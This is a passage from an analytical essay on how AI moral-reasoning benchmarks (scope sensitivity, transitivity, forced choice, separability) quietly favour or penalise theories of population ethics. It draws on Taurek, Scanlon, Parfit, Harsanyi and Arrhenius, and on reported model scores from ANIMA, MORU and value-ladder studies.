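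The couple must either have Ann or not, and an adviser who says "neither is better" has not made that decision for them. But having to pick an option doesn't mean ranking it higher. Broome himself suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility, on which the couple does nothing wrong either way. On that view, "either choice is fine" is good advice, and a forced choice prevents a model from giving it.

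The reply has more force when a model makes a series of choices. Suppose it has arranged for H and someone offers N instead. It tosses a coin, since neither is better. If it switches, someone offers L, and it tosses again. It ends up with L 25% of the time, although it could have kept H, which is better for Ann and worse for nobody. A person with value gaps can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but she has to remember her earlier choices. An evaluator could test whether a model does the same by making both offers in one conversation and checking whether it ever accepts L after giving up H.

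## Checks that more harm counts for more

Evaluators use scope-sensitivity checks to find out whether a model responds in much the same way to a disaster that kills ten thousand people as to one that kills ten, or to a severe harm as to a mild one. A model could have this fault even if it picked the right option from every pair. Nearly every moral theory implies that more harm should count for more in some sense, but there are several such senses, and some theories support only one or two of them.

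### The bird survey

Scope tests come from environmental economics. Economists put a price on damage such as an oil spill using contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating the value people place on things just because they exist. Respondents say how much they would pay to prevent some damage, and a scope test checks whether their answers rise with the amount of damage.

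The most famous failure comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010; first published in 1992). Respondents said what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. Depending on the version of the survey, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

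Economists and psychologists disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong and, if so, what. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that the amount they will pay for it hardly depends on how much good the cause does. Defenders of contingent valuation pointed to many other surveys in which people offered to pay more for larger benefits. They also noted that the bird survey had described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which may all have sounded equally small. Exxon held the copyright to the original edition, and after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 it had an interest in showing that such surveys are unreliable.

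Payments are also a poor measure of how bad people think something is. At the same rate per bird, a respondent who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000. She might think that 200,000 deaths are 100 times as bad as 2,000 and still not have $8,000 to spare. No respondent gave inconsistent answers either, because each saw only one of the three numbers.

Unlike a shopper, a language model doesn't spend its own money, and an evaluator can show the same model every number. Giving the same response to every number is therefore harder to excuse in a model, but whether it is a mistake still depends on which response the evaluator was looking for.

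### Four things an evaluator could want

An evaluator who wants more harm to count for more could have any of these claims in mind:

- It is worse when more individuals suffer the same harm.
- Concern should grow in proportion to the number of victims, so that 100 deaths are 100 times as bad as one.
- Enough small harms can outweigh a large one.
- It is better when there are more happy individuals.

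The total view implies all four, as long as each victim loses the same amount of well-being. Someone who doesn't hold the total view can accept some of them and reject others. Suppose a death has a badness of 100 and a single headache has a badness of 1. If the badness of *n* headaches is *n*, it grows in proportion to the number of headaches, and more than 100 headaches outweigh the death. If it is √*n*, it doesn't grow in proportion, but more than 10,000 headaches still outweigh the death. If it is 50*n*/(*n* + 49), each extra headache makes things worse, but the total never reaches 50, so no number of headaches outweighs the death.

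Even if a harm counts in proportion to the number of people who suffer it, many small harms need not outweigh one large harm. On a lexical view, 100 headaches can be exactly 100 times as bad as one, while a death is worse than any number of headaches. None of these claims about harm implies anything about whether it is good to create happy individuals.

### Taurek and Scanlon on numbers

In a well-known paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek rejects even the claim that more victims make things worse. He imagines having a drug that can save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others who need a fifth each. Taurek says he would toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance of survival, because none of them stands to lose more than one life. Similarly, he thinks that many people's minor headaches never add up to anyone's migraine.

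Taurek also argues that David could permissibly keep the drug if he owned it. Taurek thinks this would be hard to explain if five deaths were simply a worse outcome that everyone, including David, had a reason to prevent. Parfit replied that people may be entitled to give priority to their own survival even when the result is worse. If that is right, David's permission to keep the drug doesn't show that a stranger with no ties to anyone involved may ignore the numbers.

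T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to explain, without adding up losses, why we should save the five. His theory holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and only the objections of single individuals count. Suppose you can save either one stranger or two. If you tossed a coin to decide, the second person in the pair could object that you were treating the case just as you would if she weren't there. Her presence therefore breaks what would otherwise be a tie. Critics such as Michael Otsuka answer that she breaks the tie only in combination with the other person in the pair, which looks a lot like adding claims together.

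Scanlon's argument doesn't extend to small harms. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter station, and freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must free Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's. But he also suggests that a somewhat less serious harm might still be relevant to a more serious one, which brings him close to limited aggregation.

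The table shows how the views respond to the four claims.

| View | More victims of the same harm is worse | Concern grows in proportion | Small harms can outweigh a large one | More happy individuals is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | Yes, for claims that count | Only if they are close in size | Takes no side |
| Scanlon | We should save the greater number | No | No, except perhaps if they are close in size | Takes no side |
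| Taurek | No | No | No | Takes no side |
| Person-affecting views | Yes, if the victims exist either way | Can accept it | Can accept it | No |

A check would be close to neutral if it tested only whether the same harm is worse when it affects more people, since few philosophers agree with Taurek that the number of victims doesn't matter in itself. A check that tested trade-offs between small and large harms would directly favor aggregative theories.

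### The rubrics of ANIMA and MORU

Two recent benchmarks in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, include a score called "scope sensitivity". *ANIMA* (Animal Norms in Moral Assessment), formerly AnimalHarmBench 2.0, tests how models reason about animal welfare. *MORU* (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty) covers alien organisms, digital minds and vulnerable humans.

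For ANIMA, a model passes on scope sensitivity if its answer prioritizes "preventing severe harm over minor harm" and puts harms to many animals ahead of harms to only a few. For MORU, the answer has to recognize that more severe harm is worse and that "harming more entities is worse than harming fewer". A second model grades each answer 1 or 0 on each dimension that applies to the question, and the benchmark reports the average.

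The documentation for ANIMA gives 0 as the mark for meeting a criterion and 1 for failing it, which must be a mistake. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), which introduced the benchmark and used it to evaluate training, defines 1 as a pass. The results also make sense only if 1 is a pass. All four models in the documentation scored between 0.97 and 1 on the control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel. According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, the post that launched the benchmark, every model it tested did perfectly on these questions.

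On ANIMA, the scope-sensitivity scores ranged from 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.64 for Grok 4 Fast. The run is undated, but it used the version 2.0 questions, which CaML, one of the two groups behind the benchmark, announced on Inspect in November 2025 and Inspect Evals replaced with a newer set in January 2026. On MORU, the scores from February 20, 2026 ranged from 0.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.2. All three models in both sets of results scored higher on MORU. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.44 on ANIMA and 0.70 on MORU. The questions differ, but MORU's criterion is also easier to meet, since an answer can meet it by recognizing that more harm is worse, without giving priority to the greater harm.

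An answer can fail by never mentioning how many animals are at stake, so Gemini's score of 0.41 doesn't mean that it treated numbers as irrelevant 59% of the time. Sentient Futures acknowledges that the benchmark penalizes short answers and refusals. One of the developers, replying to a comment on the post, reported that models scored near 100% when they had seen the rubric. The low scores therefore probably reflect models' moral views less than what they happen to mention.

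Both benchmarks score scope sensitivity by grading one answer at a time, without comparing answers. A model could therefore give the same advice about ten animals and ten thousand and pass both times by remarking that the number matters. The bird survey was a better scope test in this respect because it compared answers about different numbers of birds.

### What a grader might read into the rubrics

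The rubrics contain only one of the four claims, that more victims is worse. MORU's wording is a little more neutral than ANIMA's, because it is about harming. Someone who kills five people wrongs each of them, so a follower of Taurek could agree that harming five is worse than harming one and still toss a coin when deciding whom to save. ANIMA's wording is about which harms to prevent, where Taurek denies that the numbers count.

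Neither rubric has a rule for cases where severity and numbers conflict. Suppose a vet can treat either one dog in agony or 500 dogs with a mild itch. Read literally, ANIMA's wording on severe harm favors the one dog and its wording on many animals favors the 500, so no choice satisfies both. A grader inclined toward totalism might fail a model for recommending the dog in agony, and a grader inclined toward limited aggregation might fail it for recommending the 500. A long answer that discussed both considerations would probably pass with either grader, whatever it recommended.

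A grader could also read into the rubric the claim that it is better for more happy individuals to exist. One MORU question is about shutting down thousands of simple virtual agents to free up resources for an upgrade. Suppose the upgrade would let the operator run ten thousand new agents with happy lives. A totalist counts their happiness as a reason to go ahead, but someone with a person-affecting view does not. The rubric doesn't penalize an answer based on the person-affecting view, but a grader who took "scope" to include everyone who might exist could still mark it down.

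It isn't known how often graders do this with scope sensitivity, but there is a worked example for another ANIMA dimension, prejudice avoidance. Asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku chose the boar, because losing it would harm the ecosystem while farmers could breed another pig. The grader failed this answer for favoring an animal because it was wild. It passed Gemini's answer, which described both options and left the choice to the user's ethical framework. A commenter on the post did not see what was prejudiced about Haiku's reasoning, and one of the developers defended the grade. The grader was applying a contested view about which reasons are morally relevant.

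Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the grader agrees with human experts. In one explanation they publish, the grader finds that an answer technically meets part of the criterion, but then fails it for not showing enough of the "observable indicators" listed in the full rubric. Sentient Futures also warns that some of the dimensions conflict, so the ideal model would not get full marks on all of them. This sensible caution is easy to overlook once a leaderboard averages the dimensions into one number.

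### Asking about numbers directly

Models do well when the comparison is explicit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models chose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. The study tested whether models write better when success would bring about an outcome they prefer, and they did not. Before running that test, Zhou and Ackerman fitted a random utility model to the choices and checked whether saving more members of the same group always had a higher value. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted value was 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match.

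They call this pattern "obvious", and it is for every view in the table except Taurek's. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a model could score a perfect 1 even if it cared almost as much about one victim as about a thousand. Some of the fitted values suggest that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one cockroach had a value of −2.49, saving two had −2.13, and saving 60 had −1.94. (The scale is centered on zero, so a negative value just means below average.) The second cockroach added 0.36, and the next 58 together added only 0.19, when proportional concern would have made them add 58 times as much as the second. These values come from how often the model chose each option, so they are only a rough guide to how much it cares.

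### Ladders of severity

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a more demanding test that varies how good or bad an outcome is while keeping the number of individuals fixed. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. The seven versions form a "value ladder", with the original in the middle. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one, or from a severe recession to a mild one.

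Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked all 146. The 100 ladders that were kept met three conditions. GPT-5.5 preferred the higher version in at least 95% of direct comparisons, it put all seven versions in exactly the intended order, and there was no strong evidence that the steps changed anything besides the intended property. The third condition was lenient, since only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly changed just the intended property at every step, and another 115 were inconclusive.

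Each model then compared each of a ladder's seven versions with the same 30 fixed statements, answering 20 times per pair, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one fixed statement as the outcome improved. The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that never go down.

The table gives this score for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. It also gives the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

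| Model | Never goes down, no reasoning | Never goes down, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

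Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are much less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had suggested, and that reasoning improves coherence but size does not. GPT-5.4 Mini scored better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The ladders do not explain the incoherence, because when the models compared two versions on the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97% of the time on average.

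A model that ignored the improvements completely would get a monotonicity score of 100%, because a flat curve never goes down. A high score is therefore not evidence of sensitivity, although a flat curve is often correct, since no improvement to a generator should make it preferable to saving a country from famine. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but the lowest percentage of upward trends, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed and 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

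Reasoning also reduced the percentage of upward trends in all six models. Reasoning may have made the models more coherent, or more likely to choose the same side of a comparison in every version they saw. Either change would raise the monotonicity score.

### When a reversal is an intransitivity

Ajayi and colleagues argue that a model that fails this test has intransitive preferences. If A+ is an improved version of A, such a model prefers A to B and A+ to A, but B to A+. However, a model can fail the test without having this cycle of preferences. If it chooses A over B 95% of the time and A+ over B only 90% of the time, the curve fails, although the model prefers both A and A+ to B. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it. The percentage of failed curves is therefore an upper limit on the percentage that contain such a cycle, and the true figure could be much lower.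 The paper's appendix describes a stricter measure, which detects repeated switches between a clear preference for the ladder's outcome and a clear preference for the fixed statement, but the main results don't include it.

A dip can occur even in the random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, in which the average values always form a single ranking. Suppose the average value of A is 1 unit above that of B and their variances add up to 1. The model then predicts that A will be chosen over B 84% of the time. Now suppose the average value of A+ is 1.2 units above that of B, but the value of A+ is more uncertain, so the variances of A+ and B add up to 4. The model predicts that A+ will be chosen over B only 73% of the time (Φ(1.2/2)), even though A+ has the highest average value of the three.

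Value gaps can also produce reversals. If there is a gap between A and B, there may still be one between A+ and B, and a model forced to choose may pick A over B and then B over A+. Its score would depend on how it chose when it had no preference. If it always chose whichever option was labeled "A", every version on the ladder would win exactly half the time, because each pair appears equally often in both orders, and the flat curve would pass. If it chose at random, the seven percentages would vary by chance, and the curve would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues ran the tests at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and they report that the win rates were usually close to 0 or 1, so random choice is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

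They found the lowest scores for religion and personal freedom, and the highest for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, though value gaps would also fit this pattern. But the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### Severity without numbers

The study leaves open whether models respond properly to numbers, because its ladders don't test any of the four claims about numbers. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that could be strengthened only in quantity, such as receiving $10 or $10 million, and told Opus 4.6 not to write ladders that went from one generator to five. The ladders test whether a better version of an outcome stays at least as attractive, a requirement that Taurek can accept as easily as a totalist.

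One version of limited aggregation is an exception, though it probably had no effect on these results. It compares every claim with the strongest claim in either group. Suppose you can save either four people who would each lose a limb, or a mixed group in which one person would lose a limb and ten would each lose a finger. With the same numbers as before (100 for a death, 60 for a limb, 35 for a finger, and a claim counts if it is at least half the strongest), the mixed group wins by 410 to 240. If the person in the mixed group who would have lost a limb will die instead, the fingers no longer count, and the mixed group loses by 100 to 240. Making one person's harm more severe has weakened the case for saving that person's group. On Voorhoeve's own principle, the fingers still count because they are compared with the four limbs, not with the death, so the mixed group still wins.

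Varying the number of harms would bear more directly on the dispute over aggregation. An evaluator could return to the choice between preventing one death and preventing *N* headaches, with *N* rising from one to a billion. A totalist would switch to preventing the headaches once *N* was large enough, while a defender of limited aggregation would prevent the death at every *N*. Neither becomes less likely to prevent the headaches as *N* rises, so both would get a perfect monotonicity score. But a score that required this likelihood to increase with *N* would penalize limited aggregation. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their framework as a training reward. If developers extended it to vary the number of harms, the choice between these two scores would determine whether the reward favored an aggregative theory.

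## What the checks imply when they are combined

A model that passed every consistency check would satisfy several axioms at once, and axioms that seem harmless individually can have strong implications when combined. Economists and philosophers have worked out which combinations imply the total view. Transitivity and completeness, the axioms that evaluators test most directly, are far from enough to imply it.

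Together they only require an ordering, which is a ranking of all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Many theories that disagree with totalism provide one. Averagism (the average view) and lexical views do, and so do these:

- A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's well-being before adding up, so adding someone improves an outcome only if her well-being is above *c*.
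- Prioritarianism adds up well-being after giving extra weight to the worse off.

- Egoism ranks outcomes by how good they are for the egoist.

A perfectly egoistic model would score as well on a transitivity test as a perfectly totalist one. Deriving a sum from an ordering requires further axioms, the most important of which concerns people who have nothing at stake.

### Separability

A ranking is separable if its comparison of two outcomes does not depend on people the choice does not affect. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, illustrate this with a parent who has a disabled child. If the parent spends extra resources on the child, the parent's lifetime well-being is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's well-being is 6, the first child's is 0 and the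 second child's is 6. The total view favors having the second child, by 12 to 11, while the average view favors helping the first, by 5.5 to 4.

Now suppose we also count Euclid, who died long ago and whose well-being was −10 in both cases. The average is then 1/3 if the parent helps the first child and 1/2 if the parent has a second. The average view now favors having the second child, although nothing about the family has changed. The total view ranks the two options as before, because Euclid adds the same amount to both totals.

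An evaluator could turn this into a same-answer check by adding a sentence about unaffected people to a scenario and expecting the same verdict. The added sentence can be relevant on the average view, even though it would look irrelevant.

Separability is powerful in combination with other axioms. Suppose that a ranking of outcomes is transitive and complete, uses only information about people's lifetime well-being, and also meets these conditions:

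- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being.
- **Strong Pareto.** If the same people exist in two outcomes, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that one is better.
- **Continuity.** Gradual changes in well-being never make the ranking jump.
- **Critical levels.** For any outcome, there is some level of well-being at which adding one more person would leave it exactly as good.
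- **Separability.** The ranking ignores both the well-being and the existence of unaffected people.

According to a theorem that Blackorby and colleagues report, the ranking must then order outcomes by the sum

*V* = Σ [*g*(*u*ᵢ) − *g*(*c*)],

where *u*ᵢ is the well-being of person *i*, *g* is a continuous function that increases with well-being, and *c* is a critical level that is the same for every outcome. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, had reached the same family of rankings with a condition about ignoring the well-being of the dead.

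Every ranking in this family is aggregative. If everyone starts out equally well off, each headache lowers the sum by the same amount, so enough headaches are worse than a death, whatever the shape of *g*. Anyone who thinks no number of headaches outweighs a death must therefore reject one of the axioms.

If limited aggregation is read as a ranking of outcomes, it conflicts with transitivity in the cycle of death, limbs and fingers. Voorhoeve's version also conflicts with separability. In Tomlin's case of two groups, its verdict reverses when we add to each group fifteen people who might each lose a finger. But fifteen people lose a finger whichever group you save. Anonymity makes it irrelevant which fifteen they are, and separability then requires us to ignore them. An evaluator who tested these two axioms could therefore penalize limited aggregation.

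A lexical view avoids the aggregative conclusion by violating continuity, but no finite test can detect the violation. If a model always treats a death as worse than any number of headaches, its answers match those of an additive view on which a death is as bad as a trillion headaches, until someone asks about more than a trillion. However large a number the evaluator asks about, an additive view with a high enough exchange rate will fit all the answers so far.

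Even the full set of axioms implies the total view only with two further assumptions. The function *g* must be linear, so that an extra unit of well-being counts equally whoever gets it, and the critical level *c* must be zero, so that adding any life worth living makes the outcome better. Same-answer and transitivity checks support neither assumption. A scope-sensitivity check might test any of four claims, one of which is that more happy individuals are better. If graders interpreted the check that way, it would help to support the second assumption. Blackorby and colleagues themselves reject a critical level of zero and recommend a positive one.

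### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum in a different way, from axioms about risk. He assumed that both individuals and society should rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He also assumed that if two gambles are equally good for each person, they are equally good for society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we can compare utilities between people and must treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

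An example with two people shows how this excludes any special concern for equality. Suppose three outcomes give them utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 5, so it is exactly as good for each of them as (5, 5) for certain. The coin toss and (5, 5) must therefore have the same social value. The social value of the coin toss is the average of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are equal if it doesn't matter who gets the 10. So (10, 0) must be exactly as good as (5, 5).

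There are several ways to resist this conclusion. The economist Peter Diamond objected that when two people have an equal claim to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them. But if society's preferences follow expected utility theory, the toss can't be better than both of its possible results. A prioritarian can also deny that utility in Harsanyi's sense measures well-being. If it is reasonable to be cautious about risks to one's own well-being, going from 0 to 5 units of utility may be a smaller gain in well-being than going from 5 to 10, in which case the sum of utilities gives extra weight to the worse off.

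The theorem also assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, so it doesn't constrain the critical level. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives a newer derivation from a different combination of axioms, which it describes as weak. The result is again a family of rankings, the simplest of which maximizes expected total well-being.

### The mere addition paradox

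Even without separability or any axiom about risk, transitivity can force people to give up something they find plausible. The best-known case is Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares three populations:

- **A** is ten people with a well-being of 100.
- **A+** is the same ten people at 100 and ten more at 20.
- **B** is twenty people at 65.

Many people make three judgments about these populations. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. B is better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. And A is better than B, because everyone in A is much better off than anyone in B. But if A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment.

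The table shows three transitive rankings, each of which conflicts with a different judgment. The lexical view in the last row ranks outcomes by the number of lives above 90 and uses total well-being only to break ties.

| View | A | A+ | B | Ranking, best first | Judgment given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 | B, A+, A | A is better than B |
| Average | 100 | 60 | 65 | A, B, A+ | A+ is not worse than A |
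| Lexical | 10 lives above 90 | 10 lives above 90 | None above 90 | A+, A, B | B is better than A+ |

All three views get a perfect score on a transitivity check, while a model that makes all three of the common judgments fails it. The check therefore pushes the model to change its judgments, but not in any particular direction.

Repeating the steps leads to a conclusion that is harder to accept than B being better than A. Each round doubles the population by adding people at a fifth of the current level, then moves everyone to 65% of the level at which the round began. After ten rounds, ten people at 100 have become 10,240 people at about 1.3. If every round is an improvement, this huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than the ten excellent lives.

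Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) formulates it as the claim that for any population in which everyone has very high well-being, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive well-being. The total view implies it directly, because enough small positive numbers add up to more than any given total. Arrhenius also reports that Parfit had doubts about mere addition when the added people are much worse off than everyone else, as they are in A+.

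A critical-level view with a positive *c* avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives just above zero count against an outcome. If *c* is below 20, the view gives the same ranking of the three populations as the total view. If *c* is above 30, it gives the same ranking as the average view. Between 20 and 30, it ranks B first and A+ last. However, a positive critical level leads to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. If *c* is 30, adding five people at 20 lowers the sum by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by 40.

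A theory that gives up completeness can keep something close to all three judgments about A, A+ and B. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga examine theories with a set of critical levels and find that, under plausible conditions, the set must be an interval. Suppose the interval runs from 10 to 40, and one outcome is better than another only if it has a higher sum for every critical level in it. Then B is better than A+, but A is not comparable to either. So A+ is not worse than A, and B is not better than A.

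A forced choice excludes this position, just as it excluded neutrality about creating Ann. If every pair must be ranked, "A+ is not worse than A" means that A+ is at least as good as A. Since B is better than A+, B must then be better than A. Here completeness does favor one side, because it turns two modest judgments into an argument for the larger population.

### When no theory can satisfy every intuition

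One might hope that some cleverer ranking would avoid all of these unwelcome conclusions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no transitive ranking can satisfy five conditions, each of which seems very hard to deny. In rough terms, they are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and better for everyone, that one is better.
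- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh the difference between excellent and barely good lives for a large enough number of others.
- **Non-Elitism.** It is worth making one well-off person slightly worse off in order to bring enough worse-off people up to the same level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of bad lives that it is never better to add than any number of good ones.
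- **Weak Quality Addition.** For any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

The total view violates the last condition. Ten people at 100 add 1,000 to the total. Ten people at −100 together with 2,001 people at 1 add 1,001, so adding the second group is better on the total view. However many people are in agony, enough barely good lives would make up for them. Average and positive critical-level views avoid this result but violate Weak Non-Sadism, because adding enough barely good lives can lower the average, or the critical-level sum, by more than a given number of bad lives would.

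The proof doesn't assume completeness, so letting a model answer "neither is better" would not solve the problem. It does assume that only finitely many levels of well-being lie between any two, so a lexical view can escape by denying that a finite series of slight differences connects a barely good life to an excellent one. However, similar theorems about risky choices don't need this finiteness assumption. Replacing one disputed condition with another may not help either, since Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* compares six, which all combine Egalitarian Dominance with different sets of other conditions.

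The theorem implies that if a test suite tested transitivity, awarded a point for each of the five conditions and included enough questions, no model could get a perfect score. A model that always gave the intuitive answer would eventually contradict itself. The total, average and positive critical-level views would each get four points out of five, so which scored best would depend on how many questions tested each condition. The suite could therefore favor or penalize totalism without its designers intending it.

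In another impossibility result that depends on separability, Blackorby and colleagues report that their first four conditions, plus a weaker form of separability, are incompatible with avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and negative critical levels all at once. Without separability, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) constructs a complete and transitive ranking that avoids both conclusions. The ranking also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, and never counts a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as a loss. However, it implies that adding one person with a well-being of zero to a world of extremely happy people can make that world much worse.

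### Large background populations

Giving up separability may make less practical difference than it seems. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) shows that many non-additive theories give nearly the same verdicts as additive ones when there are enough unaffected people. For example, the average view converges on a critical-level view whose critical level is the average well-being of the unaffected population.

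The populations A, A+ and B show how quickly this can happen. Suppose *Z* other people exist whatever we choose, with an average well-being of zero. The overall averages are then 1,000/(10 + *Z*) for A, 1,200/(20 + *Z*) for A+ and 1,300/(20 + *Z*) for B. When *Z* is 0, the average view ranks A first. Once *Z* reaches 24, it ranks B above A. Once *Z* reaches 41, it also ranks A+ above A, and from then on it ranks all three populations as the total view does.

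The real background population is much larger than 41. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, while fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today. Most of these mammals were small and short-lived, so their average lifetime well-being was plausibly close to zero. If so, an averagist should give much the same advice as a totalist about most decisions that affect people now alive. She could avoid this by counting only those her choice could still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas object that she would then no longer be trying to improve the world as a whole.

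They prove similar results for several egalitarian theories, which converge on prioritarianism. One theory they consider gives each person a weight that shrinks geometrically with her rank from worst off to best off. It converges instead on a separable view that gives absolute priority to the worse off, so it never becomes additive in the ordinary sense.

These results don't extend to limited aggregation or to person-affecting views. The theories that Tarsney and Thomas study depend only on how many people have each level of well-being. Limited aggregation also depends on what each person stands to lose compared with the alternative, and adding a large population with nothing at stake doesn't change those losses. If someone would save one life rather than prevent any number of headaches, the many mammals that lived in the past give her no reason to change her mind.

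The results make an averagist's answers to test questions hard to interpret. She should prefer A if she treats A and B as the only people who ever exist, but probably B if she thinks of them as living in the actual world. An evaluator testing whether a model accepts the average view therefore has to specify who else exists.

### Which theories pass which checks

A theory that violates an axiom can still pass a test based on that axiom if the test omits the cases in which the violation occurs. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the facts, all the theories imply the same response to climate change. A test made up of such cases could not distinguish between the theories.

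The table below covers transitivity, forced choice, separability and two kinds of scope sensitivity. It leaves out option order, which no theory treats as morally relevant. "Depends" means the theory fails only on the questions described. An asterisk marks an inference about how someone who held the theory would answer. The other entries follow from a theorem or from the theory's definition.

The total, critical-level and prioritarian views share a row because they pass all five checks. To separate the total view from the other two, an evaluator would have to ask whether adding a barely good life makes things better, and whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

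| Theory | Transitivity | Forced choice | Ignoring unaffected people | More victims of the same harm is worse | Enough small harms outweigh a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, critical-level and prioritarian views | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Average view | Pass | Pass | Depends: fails if population size varies | Pass | Pass |
| Lexical view | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass* | Depends: fails if only the large harm is serious |
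| Anti-aggregation | Pass* | Pass* | Pass* | Fail* | Fail |
| Egoism | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Fail* | Fail* |
| Limited aggregation | Depends: fails on cases like death, limbs and fingers | Pass* | Depends*: fails on cases like Tomlin's two groups | Pass* | Depends: fails if the harms are too far apart in size |
| Person-affecting view with value gaps | Depends*: fails if people are added and "neither" is not allowed | Depends: fails if people are added | Pass* | Pass* | Pass* |
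| Person-affecting view that counts only people who exist either way | Depends: fails if people are added | Pass* | Pass* | Pass* | Pass* |

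## Whether models' answers lean toward aggregation

The theories that pass every check are aggregative, but a model that does well on the checks may not follow any of them. Researchers have measured how "utilitarian" models are, mostly with dilemmas about killing or saving people. Few of these dilemmas can distinguish a model that accepts aggregation from one that limits it.

The table shows how four views answer three questions. The constraint is a rule against killing.

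| View | Save five people from death, or one? | Kill one person to save five? | Prevent one death, or enough headaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, no constraint | Five | Yes | Headaches |
| Total view with a constraint | Five | No | Headaches |
| Limited aggregation, no constraint | Five | Yes | Death |
| Limited aggregation with a constraint | Five | No | Death |

Trolley problems and questionnaires mostly contain versions of the first two questions, so the answers show whether a model counts lives and whether it accepts a constraint. Only the question about headaches distinguishes the total view from limited aggregation.

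### Saving the larger group

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* tested models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five people, described by age, gender, fitness or social status. When the groups differed in size, the researchers scored the models' choices for "utility", from 0 for always saving the individual to 1 for always saving the group. The average was 0.79 when models reasoned before deciding and 0.64 when they decided first. For example, reasoning first made models more willing to save five criminals rather than one doctor.

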